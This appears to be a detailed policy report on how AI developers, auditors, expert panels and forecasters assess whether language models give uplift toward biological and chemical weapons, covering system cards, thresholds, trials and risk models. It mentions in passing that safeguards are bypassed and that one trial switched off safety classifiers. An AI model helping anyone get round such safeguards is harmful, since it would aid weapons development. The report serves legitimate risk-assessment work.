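Ho and Berg concluded that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. These positions are compatible because Anthropic described the safeguards as a precaution. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have a basic scientific education, but it had not claimed that the model could enable an amateur to develop such weapons.

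Earlier models had done badly on some tests, which was a reason to think they would be of little help to an attacker. Opus 4 did well on most of them, so that reason no longer applied. The tests left out important obstacles, including the need for hands-on skill and access to equipment, but Ho and Berg were unsure how much protection those obstacles gave. They also thought the tests covered a decent part of the work an attacker would need to do. Because there was no good evidence either way, they agreed that Anthropic could not rule out the risk.

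The argument works best for safeguards with few drawbacks. Anthropic's deployment measures narrowly targeted certain weapons-related tasks, so most users would lose little if the precaution proved unnecessary. The same uncertainty would not automatically justify halting development. Once models saturate the easier tests, "cannot rule out" will apply to almost every new leading model, so it will do little to show which ones need stricter measures.

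Stein-Perlman was more critical of developers that had declared their models below a threshold. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, but the company did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help people through the main bottlenecks, but it published only multiple-choice results without human scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest.

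Stein-Perlman also criticised Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that it released without the new safeguards. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be dangerous, and Anthropic did not say which tests it had based its decision on.

His other complaint concerned elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research task rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one. The task was not about biology, and Stein-Perlman admitted he had picked striking examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not how much developers underestimate their models in general.

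### Applying the STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, gives auditors a more systematic way to find such gaps. Its creators consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a report could score well even if the evaluation was poor.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three analysts graded the reporting separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Afterwards, they invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one card, and seven were met by none. No card gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. All three analysts had helped to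 write STREAM, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

Many of the gaps in the developers' reports would be easy to fill. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Each could have added the figures that the others reported.

The table below applies STREAM's six groups of criteria, shortened to six questions, to the biology section of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The official standard covers only benchmarks, but the questions are also useful for human trials.

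| Question | What Anthropic reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat does the test concern, and what result would matter? | The relevant threat and a "benchmark of notable capability" for each test | No example questions |
| How did the evaluators build and mark the test? | A 96-point marking scheme for the main expert trial | Readers must consult earlier cards for details of the older automated tests |
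| Which version of the model did they test, and how? | Versions with safeguards removed, access to research tools, and the best score from several versions | No full prompts, and human testers used an earlier version |
| How certain are the results? | Average scores, and the number of attempts at one automated task | No confidence intervals in the text |
| How do people perform? | An internet-only group in one trial, and 57 people on a sequence-design task | No human scores for the long virology tasks |
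| Does the conclusion follow, and what would change it? | A conclusion for each capability threshold | No rule for combining the tests |

This reporting is better than what Ho and Berg found in most cards a year earlier. The most serious gap is the lack of a rule for combining the tests, because they gave mixed results.

### Comparing results with thresholds

Anthropic used two capability thresholds in the Mythos Preview card. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. As CB-2 was worded at the time, a model reached it if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

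| Test | Relevant threshold | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | CB-1 | Median uplift grade of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 |
| Virology protocol trial | CB-1 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 |
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | At least 22.1% | 57.4% |
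| Expert red-teaming | CB-2 | At least a third of experts, and no fewer than three, give a grade of 4 | No expert did |
| Catastrophic scenario trial | CB-2 | One credible plan to which the model contributed substantially | None |
| Sequence design and prediction | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of human participants, then above the best | Above the 75th percentile, below the best |

On CB-1, the model reached the notable level on every test in the table except the protocol trial, although its score of 0.81 on one of the long tasks was barely enough. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. That decision follows from the results, and an auditor can accept it without settling whether the model crossed CB-1.

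The CB-2 decision depends much more on expert opinion. Red-teamers found that the model was good at bringing together published research, but it tended to propose overly complicated plans and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic acknowledged that its models now saturate many of its most objective tests across all kinds of risk, which leaves it more dependent on subjective judgement. It also dropped biology tests that an earlier model had saturated, which saves effort but makes it harder for outsiders to compare models over time.

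### What the expert trials showed

For the virology protocol trial, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Assessors checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

Anthropic compared six people using only the internet, ten using Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve using Mythos Preview. It also had the model produce five plans by itself. The evaluation had 28 participants, and a reviewer who reports 33 has wrongly counted the model's five plans as people.

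Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said the Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of the internet-only group. In an earlier trial, ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. Opus 4.5 may not have been the better model, since its users had four days instead of three to fit in their work, and the groups were small. Because of the small groups, the drop from 6.6 to 4.3 is also only a rough guide to how much the model had improved.

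Anthropic's notable level is an average of 1.8 critical failures, which is 10 per cent of 18. The best plan written with Mythos Preview had two, so even the most successful participant did worse than the average Anthropic required. The level is cautious in one respect. A single critical failure would stop a plan from working, so a group could reach the level without producing a workable plan.

The five plans the model wrote alone averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the plans people wrote with its help. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar with novices, but the users in this trial were trained biologists. Five plans are too few to show that the model does better alone, but there is little sign that the biologists improved its work. The trial tested only written plans, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect plan would be difficult to carry out.

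Anthropic's "catastrophic scenario uplift trial" is harder to interpret. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans, and outside experts judged how much the model had contributed. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group that worked without AI, so the trial does not measure uplift in the usual sense. It does provide expert opinion on what the biologists produced with the model.

### The change to the CB-2 threshold

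Anthropic made similar decisions about later models. It treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. However, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. In July, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same category and judged it no riskier than Mythos 5 in this area. In September, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

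The meaning of "Not CB-2" changed during this period. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the threshold once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 comes close to describing a model that has crossed the old threshold, but under the new wording a model can provide significant uplift and remain below it.

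Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. The April card, published before the change, is evidence for this. In it, Anthropic wrote that it intended CB-2 to mark a major step, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. It noted that on a very literal reading many models already gave "significant help", and said it would probably revise the wording. Still, a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it asks readers to trust its account of what it originally meant. A reviewer should quote the wording in force on the date of each decision.

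### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can check arithmetic, compare cards, and rerun public benchmarks on models they can use. They could not rerun benchmarks on Mythos Preview in April 2026, because Anthropic had not made it generally available. They also normally cannot use the versions without safeguards that developers test, or read the participants' plans and the assessors' marks.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), independent reviewers examined the latest decision. Based on the public evidence, they agreed that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but they objected that the decision depended so heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

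The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the sequence-design task. People had two to three hours, while the model had one million tokens, the units of text it processes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the experts' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Those prices alone give a ratio between 6 and 15, so the estimate presumably also includes the model's computing time. Cost is a poor guide to whether a larger budget would have helped the model. The reviewers suggested a better test, in which Anthropic would show how the score changes as the budget grows.

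Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological conclusions. Anthropic did report outside testing of Mythos 5.1 by METR, but the reviewers found none for biology. Outside checks matter because outsiders who see private evidence sometimes disagree with the developer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns AI research rather than biology, considered non-public material from Anthropic and still found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

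Outside testing has limits too. SecureBio has assessed OpenAI models before release and published its own reports, but said in one that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards. *Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

### The case for withholding detail

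Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A full account of a dangerous test could show an attacker which information matters or where a model is most useful. Published test questions can end up in training data and inflate later scores. Elicitation details can also help attackers or have commercial value.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers for deciding how widely to share information about evaluations. Developers could usually publish participant profiles, example tasks, main findings and limitations. They would share full threat models and detailed methods only with trusted organisations, and would disclose specific weaknesses and private datasets only in confidence. The tier can change with the results, so a task that is safe to publish when models fail it may become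 sensitive when they succeed.

Security concerns do not explain all the gaps that auditors found. The Forum lists example tasks as suitable for publication, yet none of the three cards that Reed and colleagues studied gave one. Ho and Berg made a similar point about the 125 per cent threshold, arguing that revealing the highest possible score would hardly help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers show sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement that it has checked them.

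Amazon has shown that a developer can publish its decision rule without publishing dangerous plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined who counts as a non-expert, limited the exercise to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and gave the comparison group ordinary internet search. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones, though this does not show that biological uplift was zero.

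Because Amazon published the design, outsiders can also find its weaknesses. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model improved existing plans by having participants write a plan without AI on one day and revise it with AI on another. No group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement from the extra time alone would count as uplift.

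## Reaching a collective judgement: expert panels and forecasts

Some important questions have not been tested in a trial. The May 2026 literature review found no wet-lab trial of experts, for example, and developers' own tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Reviewers then turn to expert judgement. Organisers can ask a group to write a text together, or ask each person for a number and combine the answers. A text can include reasons and exceptions, but two readers may understand "substantial" very differently. A number looks precise even if the person who gave it was guessing.

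### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The section on biological and chemical risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a prominent example of the first method. The report is the second edition of a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. An Expert Advisory Panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then review the combined draft. The writers have full discretion over the content and act on comments "where appropriate", so reviewers cannot veto a sentence.

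More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominated members of the advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported the work. An independent team wrote the biological section with the panel's advice, so it would be wrong to say that 30 countries agree with it. This is a looser agreement than that of the National Academies committee, whose members agreed on their findings.

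In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that predates the 2026 edition, Bengio separated his own opinions from the text by giving some of his views as an AI researcher and not as chair. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose tests supply much of the evidence in the biological section. They were well placed to correct mistakes about those tests, but also had an interest in how the section described them.

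### How the report's position changed

The January 2025 edition reported that new language models could write technical plans that surpassed those of specialists with doctorates, but that it was unclear how useful the models would be to novices. The first Key Update, a short interim report published in October 2025, recorded that developers had begun releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The February 2026 edition lists these releases among the main developments since the January 2025 edition. It adds that models now match or exceed experts on many relevant benchmarks, and that AI agents can operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment.

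*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on the two editions, describes the year as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". Bengio and colleagues are more restrained, calling the evidence of real-world uplift mixed and noting that substantial uncertainty remains about the effect on risk. Most changes between the editions concern what models can do and how developers responded, with much less new evidence about what people achieve with the models.

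The section says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", but adds in the same sentence that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Quoting the finding without that caveat would overstate the evidence.

The sentence refers to "studies", but its comparison with the internet depends heavily on one trial by Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues cite three sources for the sentence, including Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and the Virology Capabilities Test. The virology test compares models with experts, so it cannot show how much better novices do with AI than with the internet. In Anthropic's trial, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group. Participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work, although Bengio and colleagues call the trial a "real-world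 uplift study". This is also the trial with the threshold of 125 per cent and the unpublished marking scheme.

Elsewhere in the section, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI access makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does. This is compatible with AI giving "substantially more" assistance. A person could get much better advice and still find the whole project only a little easier, because the physical work remains.

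The section also went out of date quickly. It mentions that the Frontier Model Forum had helped fund another trial of novices, whose results were not yet published. Hong and colleagues published their non-significant wet-lab result later that month. Bengio and colleagues would have had to weigh that result against Anthropic's if they had finished a few weeks later.

### The London statement and the NTI scan

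The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading scientists, produced a more strongly worded consensus statement in April 2026. Participants drafted and signed it after meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published it in Chinese and English. Much of the statement is about cyberattacks, which the signatories consider the more immediate danger, but they see the same pattern in biology "on a slower timeline".

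The signatories say that controlled studies show "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation over Internet access alone". They do not repeat the International Report's call for larger studies. They also say that, as of mid-2025, AI could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. That fits the results of Hong and colleagues, whose AI group did better on most individual steps, but it omits that slightly fewer people in that group completed the core tasks. A large group can easily agree on a sentence like this because it is true and nobody has to decide how much the omitted result matters.

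The statement also calls on the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test whether models help experts and non-experts misuse biology. It also asks for public authorities to get early access to the most worrying systems, so that developers do not make the important decisions alone. Because the statement was meant to persuade governments as well as summarise evidence, a reviewer should check its factual claims against the trials before relying on them.

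NTI's horizon scans fall between a joint statement and a collection of individual opinions. For the spring 2026 edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, Teran (2026) interviewed experts and summarised their views without asking them to approve a joint position. Teran describes the early results of uplift studies as a "mixed picture", but considers such studies substantially more informative than typical benchmarks. Several experts complained that researchers had produced many evaluations before anyone had decided how much risk was acceptable, which makes the results hard to turn into policy.

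The experts expected language models and biological AI tools to improve steadily over the next 6 to 18 months. Over two to five years, they thought the most important development would probably be automated cycles in which a model designs molecules, a laboratory tests them and the model learns from the results. Such systems might remove the need for some wet-lab skill. Teran's interviews ended around 1 April. Later that month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Teran supplemented the forecast of steady improvement with a section on "step-changes" in the abilities of language models.

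### What agreed wording can hide

Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts" consider equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures to be serious obstacles for novices, and that people still debate whether AI mainly helps novices or those who already have expertise. But they don't say how many experts hold each view, or how confident those experts are.

Vague wording can also hide disagreement. Someone who thinks AI has doubled the chance of an attack and someone who thinks it has increased that chance by a tenth could both accept that AI "may increase" the risk. If each expert wrote down a probability before seeing the draft, the group could see how much they disagree and publish the spread of answers beside the text, along with any dissent.

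### The 2025 forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, asked for numerical estimates from the start. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included university laboratory heads and think-tank researchers. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab biology.

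The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, each supposing that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have a particular capability. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In another, it enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus that infects people.

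If the annual probability is *p*, and it stays the same and is independent from year to year, the probability of at least one such epidemic in ten years is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Condition | Experts' median for one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | About 3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | About 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% | About 12% |
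| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | About 4% |

The ten-year figures make the annual ones easier to grasp, but the experts gave only annual estimates. Converting them to ten years assumes a constant rate, although AI is likely to improve over that time, and screening and vaccines may too. The institute also explained in a later survey that its definition of "human-caused" includes accidental releases, such as a laboratory leak. The 0.3 per cent therefore covers more than bioterrorism, and more still than bioterrorism that depends on AI.

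The last row combines several measures. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, developers would keep their leading models closed, so that people could not download them, and would protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Major economies would also require synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. By the experts' median forecasts, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts were asked to assume that the measures were in place, so they did not have to judge whether governments would adopt them. The London signatories also describe current safeguards as "fragile and routinely bypassed".

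### When the condition came true early

Most participants thought AI would not match the top virology team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thought models had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

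This undermines the baseline as well as the timing forecast. The overall probability of an epidemic cannot be lower than the part that comes from the scenario in which AI passes the test. For someone who held both median figures, and who gave the scenario a probability *q*:

0.3% ≥ 1.5% × q, so q ≤ 20%

Such a person must have given the scenario at most a one-in-five chance. Once it had happened, they could not keep the 0.3 per cent estimate without some new reason.

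But the experts' estimate isn't necessarily 1.5 per cent now. When they imagined AI passing the test by early 2026, they may have assumed that AI would have advanced surprisingly fast in every respect, including its ability to guide physical work. A model that passes the test without those other abilities is less alarming. After seeing the result, the experts may also have concluded that the test was easier than they had thought.

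A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some support to this more cautious reading. Its 77 respondents answered after August 2025, when o3 had already met the condition, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. They were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's result. Still, they did not forecast as if the virology test had multiplied the risk by five. Anyone citing the 2025 study should give both figures and add that AI met the condition years earlier than the panel expected.

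### What a median leaves out

A median can hide a minority view just as agreed wording can. If five experts estimate the annual risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent, the median is 0.3 per cent, but the mean is about 2.3 per cent, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. Using the median keeps one careless answer from distorting the result, but it also discards a warning if the person who gave the highest estimate knows something the others don't.

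The real answers varied widely too. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at or below 0.005 per cent, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The virology condition raised the experts' median only fivefold in the 2025 study, so the spread in respondents' starting estimates was much larger than the change in typical estimates in response to AI.

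The two groups in the 2025 study may also have reacted differently. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', but the superforecasters' median reportedly rose only from 0.38 to 0.7 per cent under the virology condition. That is roughly a doubling, while the experts' median rose fivefold.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters usually learn how good they are by comparing their predictions with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If there is no large human-caused epidemic in 2028, a forecast of 0.3 per cent scores 0.000009 and one of 1.5 per cent scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, and the difference between them is little evidence of which forecaster understood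 the risk better.

Many years of data would hardly help. A year without an epidemic is only slightly more likely if the true risk is 0.3 per cent than if it is 1.5 per cent:

0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012

It would take about 190 such years in a row for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. AI and biosecurity would have changed radically long before then.

Researchers can instead score forecasts of related events that happen sooner. Parry and colleagues did this with Hong and colleagues' trial. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted how many novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks. The uplift columns below compare the median predictions in each row.

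| Group | Internet alone | With AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the two completion rates, and the virologists' were furthest away. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may matter more here than subject knowledge, but they caution that this is a single, noisy result. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do in general, but their predicted relative uplift was the closest to the trial's and almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated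 with their statistical model.

Experts in the first study underestimated how soon models would do well on a test, while those in the second overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. No simple correction, such as assuming that experts are always too slow to recognise what AI can do, would therefore fix both errors. The errors are consistent with each other if a model's good answers are harder to use than most people expect.

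Success on these questions is also little evidence that someone can predict an outbreak, which is rarer, because a person can be right about novices in a laboratory and wrong about terrorists, accidents or the spread of a disease. The 15 people who best predicted the trial and related outcomes gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 per cent, not far from the whole group's 0.3 per cent.

### How the results changed people's minds

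Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The change was modest given that most of them had expected AI to help much more than it did, but a trial of novices is relevant to only part of the risk.

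Parry and colleagues also asked respondents how a different trial result would change their forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median outbreak forecast would roughly double, to 0.7 per cent. Stating this in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. However, the respondents did not expect that result soon. They predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030, which new trials could check.

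Respondents' answers were closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results and to respondents having seen each other's forecasts, but the two effects cannot be separated using the survey. The trial evidence should improve the forecasts, while moving towards the group may only lead respondents to share the same errors.

### Panels with shared members and sources

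The same people often serve on several panels, so agreement between panels may be less convincing than it seems. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio also chairs the International Report and signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, and the other three are among the report's senior advisers. Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe co-wrote the 2025 forecasting study and informally reviewed the International Report. Anson Ho, who audited developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, belongs to the International Report's writing group.

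Some overlap in who takes part is unavoidable in a small field, and it brings in people who know the evidence well. The panels also read the same studies. The Virology Capabilities Test is evidence for the International Report's account of expert-level models and the basis for the best-known condition in the forecasting study. If the test overstates what models can do for a real user, the error will affect both.

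Shared sources also make a single panel less informative than its size suggests. If *n* people's errors are equally large, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (rho), the panel's average is about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With an assumed correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 46 experts provide about as much information as three independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among biosecurity experts, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that adding more people who have read the same material would barely help. A panel would gain more from a few members with different knowledge, such as investigators who have studied failed attacks.

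### Better ways to ask

Organisers can reduce some of these faults by changing how they question the experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. The answers are usually anonymous, so a junior member can disagree with a famous one. The method can still encourage conformity, so organisers should publish the first-round answers.

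The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", also has two rounds of estimates with a discussion between them. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Thinking about the extremes first reduces overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines this four-step questioning with a Delphi study. Its experts estimate how a model with a given level of ability would change each part of a risk scenario, because no direct formula connects test scores to harm.

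In the same methodology, language models acting as simulated experts answer the questions. This is cheap, and human experts who understand both AI and biology are scarce. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were interested in the approach. Some found it promising that simulated experts had produced estimates closely correlated with those of people, while others worried that the approach was new and largely unproven. The correlation is limited reassurance, since models trained on experts' writing may reproduce the experts' mistakes. The workshop participants also noted that groups of human experts disagree with one another, so human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging simulated ones.

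## Moving from measured help to a judgement of risk

A benchmark measures what a model can answer, and an uplift trial measures what people can do with its help, but neither measures the probability of an attack. To judge risk, a reviewer has to add premises that the test did not examine. Think-tank reviews often disagree because they treat those premises differently.

### The added premises

Inferring risk from measured help assumes, among other things, that AI helps with the hardest step. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides deliberate harm into a series of planning and physical stages and considers how to intervene at each. A trial usually covers only a few stages. If most attackers would fail at a stage outside the trial, AI's help with the tested stages may add little risk.

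A reviewer also has to assume that someone who intends harm would use the help. People in a trial work towards goals the organisers set, so their results are not evidence about intent. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes a former White House official who said that classified records contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state attackers. Outsiders cannot check how close those calls were, or whether AI would have made a difference. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay on why attacks are so rare, says that the people who understand the threat best work in laboratories and government and seldom write about it publicly. Advocacy groups write about it instead, and they have an incentive to stress the worst cases.

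The last premise is that safeguards and physical barriers would fail. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers and supplied a laboratory. Their result therefore applies to people who have got past the developer's protections and gained access to a laboratory.

### A worked chain

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose an attack has three steps, with success rates of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10. Each rate applies to people who have completed the steps before it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is:

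0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.001

If AI doubles the success rate at the first step, the chance becomes:

0.40 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.002

Relative uplift is the same for the first step and the whole attempt, because both become twice as likely to succeed. Absolute uplift falls from 20 percentage points at the first step (20% to 40%) to 0.1 points overall (0.1% to 0.2%). A writer could truthfully report that AI doubled the chance of success, or that it added one success per 1,000 attempts.

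Doubling either of the other rates would also give 0.002, but the largest possible gain depends on which step AI helps with, because no success rate can exceed 1. Perfect help with the first step would raise the overall chance fivefold, to 0.005, compared with twentyfold, to 0.02, for the step that only 5 per cent of people pass.

These are chances per attempt, so the risk in a given year also depends on how many people try. With ten attempts a year, doubling the success rate would raise the expected frequency from one success in 100 years to one in 50 years. If AI also persuaded ten more people to try each year, the frequency would rise to one in 25 years.

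### When the multiplication fails

The calculation assumes that the later success rates stay the same when AI improves an earlier one. They may fall. Suppose the 20 people in 100 who pass the first step unaided have a 5 per cent chance at the second, but the 20 extra people whom AI helps through have only a 1 per cent chance. The average at the second step drops to 3 per cent:

0.40 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.0012

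The overall chance then rises by a fifth instead of doubling.

A trial of one step can also underestimate the overall effect, because one AI system may help at several steps. If it doubled all three rates, the overall chance would rise eightfold, to 0.008, but a trial of the first step alone would show only a doubling. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate biological AI tools. That is only an early part of using such tools, but it suggests that language models may help with design as well as planning.

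People may also try more than once. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of success on each try has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries. If AI only saved people enough time to try more often, it would still raise the risk, even if each try were no more likely to work.

Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can mislead for a similar reason. If two safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attackers and fail independently, 1 per cent get past both, but if the attackers who get past one always get past the other, 10 per cent get past both.

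Finally, success at each step does not guarantee that the results fit together. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that weapons programmes have often struggled to combine them. Each stage requires different skills and exposes the material to contamination and other changes. Combining success rates measured separately for each step would leave out these failures and overstate the risk.

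### A chain built from expert estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied this approach to one scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated each factor from historical cases, forecasts and interviews. He then supposed that AI had become a good coach for both laboratory work and attack planning. He counted AI as a good laboratory coach if, in a trial, it enabled an additional 10 per cent of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a complex virus.

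| Group | Number of people | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would try in a given year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | About 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% with AI | 0.3, unchanged |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | About 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | About 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

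Righetti also estimated how many attackers the authorities would stop, and he put the chance of an attack growing into an epidemic at about 20 per cent. In his model, better AI raises the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. His 90 per cent ranges, 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the improvement in AI and 0.15 to 13 per cent after it, are wide and overlap. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

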